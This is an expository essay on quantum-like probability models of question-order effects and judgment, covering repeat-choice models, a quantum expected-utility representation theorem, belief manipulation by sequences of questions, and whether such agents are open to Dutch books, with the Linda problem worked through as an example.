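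*Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* (Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder, 2018) takes up the challenge with "repeat-choice" models, in which people sometimes answer the second question by repeating their answer to the first. A simple model of this type fits the Clinton and Gore poll. Suppose that 47% of people think both men are honest, 5% think only Clinton is, 28% think only Gore is, and 20% think neither is. Suppose also that a third of each group repeat their first answer, whatever they think of the second man, and that the rest answer both questions sincerely. The table compares the model's percentages with the actual ones.

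| Called honest | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Only Clinton | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Only Gore | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
| Neither | 28.9 | 29.3 | 21.3 | 21.7 |

The model satisfies the QQ equality exactly. A third of people hold different opinions of the two men, and two thirds of those people report the difference, so 22% of people give different answers whichever man they are asked about first. In this model, people sometimes report their opinions inaccurately, but the opinions themselves never change.

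This model can't explain all the surveys. Repetition pulls the two approval rates towards each other, so it can't account for the wider gap in the Gingrich and Dole poll or the rise in both rates in the poll on racial hostility. An ordinary explanation of those polls needs another mechanism. But the model shows that satisfying the equality doesn't prove a belief state is quantum-like. In 2026 *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* still called the equality a signature of quantum-like structure. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, from the same year, proves that a symmetric form of repetition satisfies it exactly, and concludes that data that pass the test are compatible with both explanations.

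The difference between the explanations matters for the coherence argument. Someone who repeats an earlier answer to seem consistent has the same opinions whatever order the questions come in. An agent like that is not a counterexample to the assumption of stable preferences, even if its answers make it look like one.

### Trouble with simple versions and repeated questions

The flat-page model makes stronger predictions than the QQ equality, and most of them are wrong. If the "yes" directions are an angle θ apart, the model gives the same probability, cos²θ, to a "yes" to B after a "yes" to A, a "yes" to A after a "yes" to B, and a second "no" after a first "no" in either order. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 92% of those who first called Clinton honest said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who first called Gore honest said the same of Clinton. Among those who answered "no" to the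 first question, 62% answered "no" to the second when Clinton came first, and 89% did when Gore came first.

In *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2016), Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci derived a set of such constraints, the Grand Reciprocity equations, and found that the vast majority of existing data sets violate them. This rules out any model that represents each answer as a single direction. Defenders of quantum cognition had already described such models as illustrations. Models with more dimensions don't have to obey the equations, but they have more quantities to adjust. Blutner and beim Graben favour the quantum approach, but in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) they warn that adjusting such quantities may fit the data without explaining them. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ask for tests designed for the larger models.

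Another objection is that the model can make people too likely to change their answer to A when they are asked A, then B, then A again. In the 30° and 75° example, after an agent says "yes" to A and then answers B, its arrow is 45° from "yes" to A. Whatever it said about B, it has only an even chance of repeating its first answer. It would be odd if people who had just called Clinton honest changed their minds that readily after a question about Gore.

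*Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) shows that changing the angles does not help. If projections represent the questions and people always repeat their answers, even with another question in between, then the order of the questions cannot matter. A more general kind of quantum measurement (a POVM) also fails, because the only POVMs that guarantee the same answer to an immediately repeated question are projections. Memory could explain why people repeat their answers, but Khrennikov and colleagues ask why similar everyday explanations could not then account for order effects too, leaving no need for quantum theory. They add that some conventional theories of choice also have trouble with repeated questions.

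One of the four authors, Jerome Busemeyer, later questioned whether people do repeat their answers. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) gave 325 participants 12 pairs of issues that had previously shown order effects. For each pair, participants rated issue A from 0 to 100, then issue B, then issue A again. They also had to memorize three-digit numbers, to discourage them from recalling their first rating. The typical participant's rating of A changed by around 10 points, and a quarter of participants typically changed theirs by over 15. The two ratings of A were less closely correlated where the ratings of A and B were less closely correlated, as the quantum model predicts.

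This is weaker support than it sounds. People can't reproduce a position on a 100-point scale exactly, so some change was inevitable, and the final question invited them to reconsider by asking what they thought "at this moment". Issues that people rate carelessly would also show weak correlations of both kinds. Busemeyer and Wang had no comparison group that rated A twice without seeing B, because they thought people in it would remember their first rating too easily. Their model, which has many more dimensions than the flat page, implies that people will switch sides on an issue at most about 10% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people often reverse a plain "yes" or "no".

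Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, instead change the mathematics while accepting that people repeat their answers. A quantum instrument specifies the probability of each answer and how giving that answer changes the state, and it allows more kinds of change than projection does. Answering question A can then permanently fix the answer to A while still shifting the answer to question B. They show that order effects and repeatable answers can occur together in such a model, and *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition, and decision making* (2023) reports that the QQ equality can hold in it too.

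This solves the logical problem but weakens the evidence from the surveys. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, found that the equality can fail for measurements more general than projections. Projections guarantee the equality but can't explain repeated answers. A modeller who uses instruments to explain repeated answers must choose instruments that satisfy the equality, so the theory no longer predicts it.

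### An order effect is not proof of unsettled answers

Two operations commute if their order does not affect the result. Rotations of a globe about two different axes do not commute, and neither do the projections for incompatible questions. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez's test compares the average answer to a question when different questions come before it. They call non-commutativity genuine if the data rule out every model in which the answers exist in advance and asking one question does not change the answers to the others.

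They also derive a test that uses three yes/no questions. The earlier example can be extended with a question C whose "yes" direction lies at 52.5°, halfway between A's and B's. An agent asked A and then C gives different answers with probability sin²22.5°, or about 0.15, and the same is true of C and B. If the answers were fixed in advance and asking didn't change them, an agent whose answers to A and B differed would also have to answer C differently from one of them. The probability of different answers to A and B could then be at most about 0.29, but in the quantum model it is 0.5.

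If data fail either test, we still can't tell whether the agent had no settled answer or had one that the earlier question changed. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez illustrate genuine non-commutativity with a point on a sphere, which each question rotates about a different axis. The point always has an exact position, so nothing about it is unsettled. Respondents who just repeat earlier answers could also fail the test on averages, because Clinton's rating would depend on whether the previous question was about someone popular. They would pass the three-question test if they repeated answers equally often for every pair of questions, because repetition would then reduce all three rates of disagreement in the same proportion.

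Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez propose trying their tests on people who have just judged the motion of dots on a screen, but they report no data. They also leave open whether any test could rule out models in which answers are settled before a question is asked and the question disturbs them. The coherence argument doesn't depend on whether a test can do this. If an earlier question changes what an agent wants, its preferences depend on order, whether or not they were settled before.

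### From judgments to preferences

We can extend the model from opinions to preferences by treating a decision as a question whose answer is an action. Economists usually assume that each agent has a fixed "type", a complete description of its tastes, beliefs and private information. Other people may not know the type, but the agent does, and its choices reveal it. Lambert-Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn (2009), in *Type Indeterminacy*, propose that an agent's type may be indeterminate until it acts. Its state gives only the probabilities of various choices. Making a choice moves the state to the corresponding type, so the decision creates a preference that did not exist before.

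The main illustration concerns workers in dangerous industries, who often neglect safety rules even though they judged the risks sensibly before taking the job. Suppose an employer imposes a dangerous task on its workers and asks only whether they will use safety equipment. All say yes, so we can put their state at 0°, the direction for using it. Now suppose the employer first lets them choose between a new job with the dangerous task and their safe routine. Let the dangerous job lie at 60° and the safe routine at −30°. A quarter of the workers choose the dangerous job, since cos²60° = 0.25, and three quarters keep their safe routine.

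The choice of job changes the workers' attitude to the equipment. Those who took the dangerous job use it with probability 0.25. Those who stayed say in a questionnaire that they would use it in the dangerous job with probability 0.75. Overall, willingness to use the equipment falls from 100% to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%. Because the total includes the workers who stayed, the fall isn't due to reckless people choosing dangerous jobs. Lambert-Mogiliansky and colleagues invented these numbers to show that the effect could be large. They suggest that people choose a job using an abstract sense of risk but decide whether to use equipment using an emotional one, and that the two are incompatible.

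A single decision cannot reveal whether an agent's type is indeterminate. If the agent makes only one choice, or only compatible ones, the model gives the same predictions as one in which fixed types are spread across a population. Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2008), in *TI-games I*, show that the same holds for games in which players move once and simultaneously. They then let the players exchange non-binding promises. In an example where the standard theory predicts that the promises will have no effect, an indeterminate player may act differently because making a promise has changed its type.

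Lambert-Mogiliansky and colleagues also describe an agent that looks rational whenever we examine only a few of its options. It faces four options, a, b, c and d, and never chooses from more than three at a time. Two choices are compatible unless their sets together contain all four options. The agent picks a from {a, b, c}, then b from {b, c, d}, and then c from {a, c}. It therefore chose a over c the first time and c over a the last time. If it had gone straight from {a, b, c} to {a, c}, it would have picked a again, but choosing from {b, c, d} in between disturbed its ranking of a and c.

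Any two consecutive choices this agent makes satisfy a version of the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition. Right after picking an option from a set, the agent won't switch to one it rejected if the set grows, and it will pick the same option again if the set shrinks but still contains that option. For any three options, the agent's choices among those three alone give a complete and transitive ranking. But no single ranking of all four options fits all its choices. The model gives the probability of each choice without deriving it from a utility function, so it doesn't settle whether an agent with incompatible questions could still maximize expected utility.

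## A representation theorem for agents with incompatible questions

An agent with incompatible questions can still maximize expected utility. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos, 2018) proves a representation theorem for such agents from axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The paper also derives how the agent's preferences must change when it answers a question if they are to stay consistent with its earlier plans. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive at every moment, but they depend on the order in which it has answered questions.

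### Bets on answers

In the flat-page model, each answer is a direction, and we find its probability by projecting the belief state onto that direction. The projection onto a direction at angle θ is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos²θ, cos θ sin θ) and (cos θ sin θ, sin²θ). The trace of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal from top left to bottom right.

Danilov and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs by a matrix too, the belief operator B. If the belief state is an arrow, B is the projection onto that arrow. The probability of an answer with projection P is Tr(PB), the sum of the diagonal entries of PB. For an arrow at 0°, B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For an answer at 30°, P has rows (0.75, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.25). The diagonal entries of PB are then 0.75 and 0, so the probability is 0.75, which equals cos²30°.

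B can also be an average of several projections, which describes an agent that is unsure which arrow is right. The extreme case is B = I/2, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. An agent with this belief operator assigns probability 1/2 to each answer to every yes/no question on the page.

A quantum lottery is a question with a prize for each answer. If the answers have operators P₁, …, Pₙ, which must add up to I, and the prizes are x₁, …, xₙ, the lottery is x₁⊗P₁ + … + xₙ⊗Pₙ. The symbol ⊗ pairs a prize with the answer that wins it. An ordinary coin toss is a quantum lottery in which both operators are I/2, because the agent's beliefs make no difference to the odds. A lottery can also use a series of questions. If P is an answer to the first question and Q an answer to the next, the operator for getting P and then Q is PQP.

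### Five axioms and a theorem

The theorem uses five axioms about preferences between quantum lotteries.

- A0, no framing. The way someone writes a lottery down makes no difference. If two answers win the same prize, for example, we can merge them: x⊗P₁ + x⊗P₂ + y⊗P₃ ~ x⊗(P₁ + P₂) + y⊗P₃.
- A1, weak order. Preferences are complete and transitive.
- A2 and A3, independence and continuity. These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, applied to quantum lotteries.
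- A4, monotonicity. If two lotteries use the same question, and the first gives at least as good a prize for every answer, the agent likes the first at least as much. In symbols, if xᵢ ≽ yᵢ for every i, then x₁⊗P₁ + … + xₙ⊗Pₙ ≽ y₁⊗P₁ + … + yₙ⊗Pₙ.

A4 resembles an axiom of Anscombe and Aumann's, while decision theorists usually assume A0 without stating it. In ordinary decision theory we can combine all questions into one very detailed question and treat every lottery as a bet on its answers. We cannot combine incompatible questions, so something else has to connect the bets on them.

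The connection A0 makes is easiest to see in three dimensions. Suppose the belief state is an arrow in a room, and one question has the answers "up", "north" and "east", while another has "up", "northeast" and "northwest". A bet pays only on "up". For both questions, the two losing answers together span the horizontal plane, so merging them gives the same lottery. The agent must therefore give "up" the same probability whichever question it faces.

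The theorem states that preferences satisfy A0 to A4 if and only if there are a utility function u over prizes and a belief operator B such that, for any quantum lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when U(X) ≥ U(Y), where

U(X) = Tr(Sh(X)·B) and Sh(X) = u(x₁)P₁ + … + u(xₙ)Pₙ.

Danilov and colleagues call Sh(X) the shadow operator of the lottery. It combines the question and the prizes in a single matrix by multiplying each answer's operator by the utility of its prize and adding the results. Multiplying this matrix by B and taking the trace gives u(x₁)Tr(P₁B) + … + u(xₙ)Tr(PₙB), the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. If the agent with its arrow at 0° receives a prize worth 10 on the answer at 30° and a prize worth 2 otherwise, the lottery is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. This is ordinary expected utility, except that the probabilities come from a belief operator. Unless the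 agent is indifferent between all lotteries, its preferences determine B completely and u except for its scale and zero point.

The proof starts with a single question, where bets on the answers work like bets on a horse race, so Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives a utility function and assigns each answer a probability. A0 then connects the results for different questions. A sure prize is the same lottery whichever question comes before it, so the utility functions must agree. The argument about "up" shows that each answer has only one probability, and a similar merging argument shows that probabilities add when answers combine. Any probabilities with these properties have the form Tr(PB) for exactly one B.

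This kind of result does not depend on completeness. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, drops that axiom and obtains a set of utility functions instead of one. Each function has its own probabilities p(s) for the states of the world s and its own belief operator ρ. It values an option f at the sum of p(s)Tr(ρf(s)) over all states, where f(s) is the operator that f assigns to state s. The agent likes one option at least as much as another only if every function in the set values it at least as highly. To get functions of this form, Duarte has to place a condition on the functions as well as on the preferences. The result suggests that an agent could have both incompatible questions and the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

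### What an answer does to preferences

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something, it still prefers the choices it had planned to make in that case. Hanany and Klibanoff describe this requirement as the primary justification for updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) formally proved how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayes' rule are related.

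Danilov and colleagues extend Ghirardato's result to incompatible questions. Let P be the projection that represents an answer to a question, and let ≽ₚ be the agent's preferences after that answer. They add two axioms.

- A5, consequentialism. After the answer P, the agent is indifferent between lotteries that could have differed only if the answer had not been P.
- A6, compatible dynamic consistency. Suppose X and Y are both compatible with the question, and differ only if the answer is P. Then X ≽ₚ Y exactly when X ≽ Y.

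Their second theorem is that complete and transitive preferences satisfy A5 and A6 after the answer if and only if the agent keeps its utility function and changes its belief operator by the rule

B → PBP / Tr(PBP).

Tr(PBP) is the probability of the answer and must be above zero. Dividing by it brings the trace back to 1. If the belief state is an arrow on the flat page, the rule turns it to the direction of the answer. Here the rule follows from a consistency requirement, whereas physicists take it as a postulate. If all the questions are compatible, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

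The proof turns each bet X into a plan that asks the question first, plays X if the answer is P, and gives a prize worth zero otherwise. After the answer P, the plan amounts to X, so by A5 the agent is indifferent between them. The plan is compatible with the question even if X isn't, so by A6 the agent ranks two such plans the same way before and after the answer. Its preference between X and another bet Y after the answer must therefore match its earlier preference between their plans. The plan for X has expected utility Tr(P·Sh(X)·P·B), which equals Tr(Sh(X)·PBP) because moving a matrix from the front of a product to the back doesn't change the trace.

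After two answers, P and then Q, the belief operator is QPBPQ, divided by its trace. If P and Q do not commute, the opposite order gives a different result. Suppose an agent answers "yes" to two questions, one with its "yes" at 30° and the other with its "yes" at 75°. The agent then chooses between a sure prize worth 0.75 and a bet that pays 1 on "yes" to the 30° question. If the 30° question came first, the agent's arrow ends at 75°, the bet is worth cos²45° = 0.5, and the agent prefers the sure prize. If the 75° question came first, the arrow ends at 30°, the bet is worth 1, and the agent prefers the bet. The agent's strict preferences are therefore opposite, even though it gave the same two answers. An agent that uses Bayes' rule would have the same beliefs in either order.

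Danilov and colleagues prove that an answer the agent was already certain of leaves its beliefs unchanged, and that an answer it was nearly certain of changes them only slightly.

### A bet that loses half its value

Example 3 in their paper shows the effect of a single question. Bet A pays 1 if the answer to a question is "yes", and bet C pays 1 if it is "no". The agent's arrow lies at 0°, along "yes", so A is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Before either bet pays out, someone asks the agent an incompatible question whose answers lie at 45° and −45°. The arrow moves to one of these directions, each 45° from "yes". Bets A and C are now each worth cos²45° = 1/2.

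The agent becomes indifferent between A and C whichever answer it gives, although it strictly preferred A beforehand. This breaks recursive dynamic consistency, the requirement that if two options would be equally good after every possible answer to a question, they are equally good before anyone asks it. For an agent that uses Bayes' rule, the value of a bet before the question is the probability-weighted average of its possible values after the answer, so one answer can lower the value only if another could have raised it. In Example 3, both answers lower the value of A from 1 to 1/2.

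Even if the agent learns only that someone has tested the question, and not the answer, its belief operator becomes the average of the two possible results, which is I/2, and A is again worth 1/2. This news would change nothing in ordinary decision theory, but in the quantum model it changes nothing only in special cases, such as when the question is compatible with the bet or with the agent's current beliefs.

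Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem odd in a theory of consistent choice. They reply that recursive dynamic consistency is appealing only if we assume that the agent's act "has no effect on the resolution of uncertainty", as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn put it in 1970. When questions are incompatible, the outcome of a bet can depend on which questions came before it. So "A" and "the 45° question, then A" are different lotteries, and an agent may value them differently.

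The theory's formulas support this reply. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections for the two answers to the 45° question. The operator for "the 45° question, then A" is P₁AP₁ + P₂AP₂, which equals I/2, and the operator for "the 45° question, then C" is also I/2. Both lotteries are therefore worth 1/2 to the agent before anyone asks anything. An agent that knows the question is coming is already indifferent between the bets, so the answer does not disrupt its plans. Only an agent that didn't expect the question will find its ranking changed.

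This fits a standard view about beliefs over time. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (Fuchs and Schack, 2011) describes an investor who buys shares at $20 and sells them at $18 the next day because his view of the market has changed. He has lost money but done nothing irrational. But he would have been foolish to pay $20 if he had been certain that he would consider $18 a fair price the next day. By this standard, an agent that values A at 1 makes a mistake if it is certain that the 45° question is coming, but not if the question is unexpected.

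Whether the reply works for real decisions depends on what the bet is about. Measuring a particle can change it, so a bet on the particle after the measurement really is a different bet. But suppose A pays out if a coin in a closed box shows heads. The agent is certain that it does, answers an unrelated question, and now gives heads a probability of 1/2, although nobody has touched the coin. The agent seems to have lost knowledge. Danilov and colleagues say the uncertainty concerns the agent's mental picture of the world, which explains how its opinion could change but does not make the new opinion as good as the old one. Their reply is more convincing when a bet depends on the agent's own reactions, such as whether it would enjoy a quiet job, because a question about money might change those reactions.

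### How far questions can move the agent

Whoever chooses the questions has a great deal of control over such an agent. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2017), in *Preparing a (quantum) belief system*, proved that a suitable series of questions can bring it to any belief state with a probability as close to 1 as the questioner likes. On the flat page, suppose the questioner wants the agent to be certain of "yes" to some question. They ask that question, and if the agent says "no", they ask the question at 45° and then repeat the original one, which now has an even chance of getting a "yes". Each repetition of these two steps halves the chance of failure, so after ten rounds it is below one in a thousand. The questioner does not need to know what the agent believed at the start.

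Even two questions can sway a decision. *Targeting in Quantum Persuasion Problem* (Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2017) describes a member of parliament who believes the terrorist threat is moderate with probability 1/5 and severe with probability 4/5. She will vote for emergency powers unless the probability of a moderate threat is at least 3/5. If an activist asks her directly which it is, she will settle on "moderate" with probability 1/5. If he first asks a well-chosen incompatible question, such as the paper's example of whether the European Union regulates the weight of cucumbers, that probability rises to 3/5 according to the paper's formula.

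No truthful information could do this to someone who uses Bayes' rule. Her probability for a moderate threat would have to average 1/5 over everything she might learn, so it could reach 3/5 at most a third of the time.

These results are upper limits on what a questioner could do. They assume that every direction corresponds to a question someone could ask, and that the agent will keep answering. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky concede that people would run out of patience. The procedure for the flat page also requires the agent to reverse a plain "no" half the time after a single intervening question, and people probably do that far less often.

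### What this does to the coherence argument

At any one moment, this agent satisfies every axiom the coherence argument requires. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and its valuations are linear in probabilities. An observer who tested it without asking incompatible questions would correctly call it an expected utility maximizer. But its choices at different times might not fit any single ranking of bets, so satisfying the axioms at each moment doesn't guarantee a stable ranking over time.

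An ordinary expected utility maximizer also changes its ranking of bets as it learns. But the same evidence always leads it to the same ranking, and it cannot expect in advance that its valuation of a bet will fall. The agent with incompatible questions lacks both safeguards. They come from the assumption that all questions are compatible, not from A1 to A4.

The agent is more stable than this suggests, because its utility function over prizes never changes. Danilov and colleagues consider only information that doesn't change the value of the prizes. If an AI of this type wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, a questioner could change its view of which factory would make the most, but not its desire for paperclips. It would be goal-directed at every moment, though easy to misdirect. The instability extends to what the agent wants if the prizes themselves depend on how it would react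 to something. For example, if questions can change whether an agent expects to enjoy a quiet job, they can change which job it wants.

The theorem also covers only some kinds of order dependence. A0 excludes framing by assumption, so people who rate a treatment more highly when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate fall outside the theory, unless the wording conveys information. Danilov and colleagues note that other decision theorists reject axioms like A0 to allow for such effects. Order enters their theory only when the agent updates on an answer or on being asked a question, so rearranging a menu would make no difference. To model someone who prefers whichever of tea and coffee they consider first, we would have to assume that considering each drink means answering a question about it, and that the two questions are incompatible.

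### A model that breaks the axioms at a single moment

*Quantum-like model of subjective expected utility* (Basieva, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) also combines utilities with quantum probabilities, but uses them to describe how an agent compares two lotteries. Each lottery has its own set of perpendicular directions in the same space, one for each outcome. The agent's belief state is the sum of two arrows, one for each lottery, and the magnitudes of each arrow's coordinates are the square roots of that lottery's probabilities. A comparison operator D contains the utility differences between each outcome of one lottery and each outcome of the other. The agent chooses the first lottery if Tr(Dσ) is at least zero, where σ is the matrix for its belief state.

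This quantity is a sum of four comparisons. In the simplest one, the agent takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A 90% chance then gets a weight of 0.75, and a 10% chance gets 0.25. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, also gives extra weight to small probabilities.

Square-root weights are enough to produce the choices in the Allais paradox. An agent that relied on this comparison alone would choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million if u($1m) > 0.75 × u($5m). It would choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million if u($1m) < 0.95 × u($5m). Many utility functions satisfy both conditions, so the agent can violate independence without answering any question between the two choices.

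Each comparison also includes a factor cos Θ, where Θ is an angle called a phase. If cos Θ is negative, the agent prefers the lottery with the lower expected utility. Basieva and colleagues interpret the phases as correlations between outcomes in the agent's mind, but the model does not fix their values in advance, which makes it easy to fit to data and hard to refute. Because the phases can differ from one pair of lotteries to the next, the rule also allows cyclic preferences. Ordinary expected utility is a special case in which the agent mixes its beliefs about the two lotteries like ordinary probabilities, all transitions between their outcomes are equally likely, and the phases cancel out.

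The two models therefore challenge different assumptions. The agent that Danilov and colleagues describe obeys independence at every moment, but its ranking depends on which questions it has answered. The agent that Basieva and colleagues describe would violate independence even if it always considered the lotteries in the same order, because their model adds the arrows for the two lotteries together, and the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

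## Whether such agents accept bets that must lose

The usual test of whether an agent's probabilities are coherent is whether they expose it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Some psychologists argue that quantum probabilities pass this test as well as ordinary ones do, even though they depend on which question the agent has just answered. This argument holds only if the order of the questions affects how the bets pay out.

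### The Dutch book theorem

Suppose a bet pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives the statement a probability of 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for buying or selling the bet. Probabilities must obey three rules: none is negative, a statement that must be true has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's probabilities break any of these rules, some set of bets at prices it considers fair guarantees it a loss.

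For example, an agent gives a probability of 0.3 to a parcel arriving on Monday, 0.3 to Tuesday, and 0.5 to "Monday or Tuesday". A bookmaker sells the agent $1 bets on Monday and on Tuesday for 30 cents each, and buys a $1 bet on "Monday or Tuesday" from the agent for 50 cents. The agent is now 10 cents down. If the parcel comes on either day, the agent wins $1 and owes $1. Otherwise no more money changes hands, so the agent loses 10 cents in every case.

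In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem, that if an agent's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets it considers fair can guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the Dutch book theorem itself shows only that an agent whose probabilities break the rules could lose. The agent can refuse to bet, it may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a generous bookmaker could use the same faulty prices to guarantee it a profit.

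### The Linda problem

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller. Under ordinary probability this is an error, called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", but many still commit the fallacy when researchers spell out the alternatives or ask them to bet.

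The quantum explanation is that people consider "feminist" first, which makes "bank teller" easier to accept because feminists have all sorts of jobs. If "feminist" lies at 30° and "bank teller" at 75°, like questions A and B in the earlier example, someone whose belief state starts at 0° gives "bank teller" a probability of 0.067 but "feminist, then bank teller" a probability of 0.375.

A bookmaker can sell this person a $1 bet on "feminist and bank teller" for 37.5 cents and buy a $1 bet on "bank teller" from them for 6.7 cents. The person is then down about 31 cents and can't win it back in any outcome. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the person wins $1 on the first bet and pays out $1 on the second. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they lose another dollar. If she isn't a bank teller, neither bet pays.

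For this reason, *The Bayesian boom* argues that anyone who uses quantum probability in this way is open to a Dutch book. It adds that Busemeyer, one of the founders of quantum cognition, had doubted the Dutch book test, partly because it assumes that people care about expected money rather than expected utility.

### Two meanings of "bank teller"

Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues later accepted the test and argued, in *The rational status of quantum cognition* (2017), that quantum probabilities pass it. They propose that the bookmaker's two bets may concern different statements. When people are asked only about "bank teller", it might mean having the characteristics of a typical bank teller. When they are also asked about "feminist", it might mean having the characteristics of a bank teller that have nothing to do with feminism. One statement could then be true and the other false.

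There are four possible combinations of "bank teller" and "feminist" with a single meaning, and eight with two meanings. The table lists them all, with the person's gain or loss from the two bets above.

| "Bank teller", asked alone | "Feminist" | "Bank teller", asked with "feminist" | Possible with one meaning? | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes | −$0.31 |
| True | True | False | No | −$1.31 |
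| True | False | True | Yes | −$1.31 |
| True | False | False | No | −$1.31 |
| False | True | True | No | +$0.69 |
| False | True | False | Yes | −$0.31 |
| False | False | True | No | −$0.31 |
| False | False | False | Yes | −$0.31 |

If "bank teller" has one meaning, the person loses in all four possible cases. If it has two, the person gains 69 cents in one of eight cases, so the loss is no longer certain and the bets are not a Dutch book. This is weak protection, since the person loses in the other seven cases. The bets are fair only if the winning case has a probability of at least 31%.

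Some versions of the judgment are still mistaken under the second meaning. "Feminist and bank teller" is true only when "bank teller", asked with "feminist", is also true, so someone who rates the combination as more likely than "bank teller" in that sense will accept bets that must lose. People who compare the two statements on the same list may be making this mistake.

Pothos and colleagues also show that, for any one order of questions, quantum probabilities obey all the rules in the Dutch book theorem. In the earlier example, the probabilities of the four pairs of answers with A first add up to 1, so the agent can bet on those pairs without a guaranteed loss. *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* explains that this protection applies when the agent bets on a restricted set of events. It fails if the agent also bets on "yes to B" without A and treats this as the same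 event as "yes to B" after A.

This defence doesn't require quantum theory. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that ordinary Bayesian models cannot produce the conjunction fallacy, but other classical models can if one question interferes with the next. Pothos and colleagues prefer the quantum version because it is less flexible, which may make it better psychology, but treating "bank teller" as two statements is enough to prevent the sure loss.

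### Do people change the question?

To test whether people treat the question differently in different contexts, Pothos and colleagues recruited 1,838 people online and divided them among six conditions. In the two Linda conditions, participants imagined 100 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers. One group saw this question on its own screen, and the other saw it together with the questions about feminists and feminist bank tellers.

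Two more conditions used the same design for Bill, an unimaginative man who might be an accountant and might play jazz as a hobby. The last two conditions concerned Julie, a teenager with a black belt in karate who is waiting alone for a bus at night. Participants estimated how many people like Julie would be scared. One group also considered whether she would see a lost kitten, and the other whether a speeding car was about to crush her.

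All three differences were in the predicted direction but small (d = 0.17 for Linda, 0.18 for Bill and 0.22 for Julie, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of their answers). Converted back from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the typical estimate rose from about 9 in 100 to 11 for Linda being a bank teller, from 5 to 7 for Bill playing jazz, and from 15 to 21 for Julie being scared. All three differences were statistically significant, but only Julie's would remain so after a standard correction for three comparisons.

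A different estimate also doesn't prove that the question's meaning changed. Someone who has just given a high number for "feminist" may give a higher number for the next item on the same screen. The separate questions about Linda came in random order, so about half of the people who saw "bank teller" on its own screen had already answered "feminist". If earlier questions matter as much as the theory requires, this made the comparison less clear. Pothos and colleagues call the result only suggestive. A conclusive test would ask the same people in both contexts, but they expect people would feel obliged to repeat their first answer.

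### When one fact decides both bets

Even if people give "bank teller" two meanings, a bookmaker can use just one. The psychologist Steven Sloman objected that there is something like a registry of people, which would show whether Linda is a bank teller however anyone asks. Pothos and colleagues concede the point. In their clearest example, people judge a Scandinavian person more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. Asking about someone's eyes doesn't change their hair colour, so the additional cases in the table are impossible, and anyone who bets on this judgment is certain to lose.

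Pothos and colleagues conclude that the judgment can be rational for someone who believes that context matters, but that this belief can be mistaken. They think it is mistaken in the Linda and Scandinavian examples.

They also describe cases in which context does matter. The parents of a baby called Eve bet on how she will be lying at 10 pm and 11 pm. If they leave her alone, she lies on her front 90% of the time. If they check on her at 10, they wake her and she rolls over. The bet on "on her front at 10 and on her back at 11" involves that check, so its probability can be much higher than 10%, even though "on her back at 11" has a probability of only 10% if nobody has disturbed her.

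In another example, a boy hears his parents ask how likely Bubbles is to have a heart attack. He thinks they mean his fish, and puts the probability at 5%. If they first mention that Bubbles might go to the supermarket, he realizes they mean his grandfather, and puts the probability that Bubbles will go to the supermarket and have a heart attack at 15%. Bets based on these two probabilities again don't guarantee a loss, because one is about the fish and the other is about the grandfather.

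A judge's opinion can also decide a bet. If the judge's view of whether Julie is scared changes with the context in the same way as the agent's, the agent's prices may match how its bets pay out. Pothos and colleagues guess that this is the most common case.

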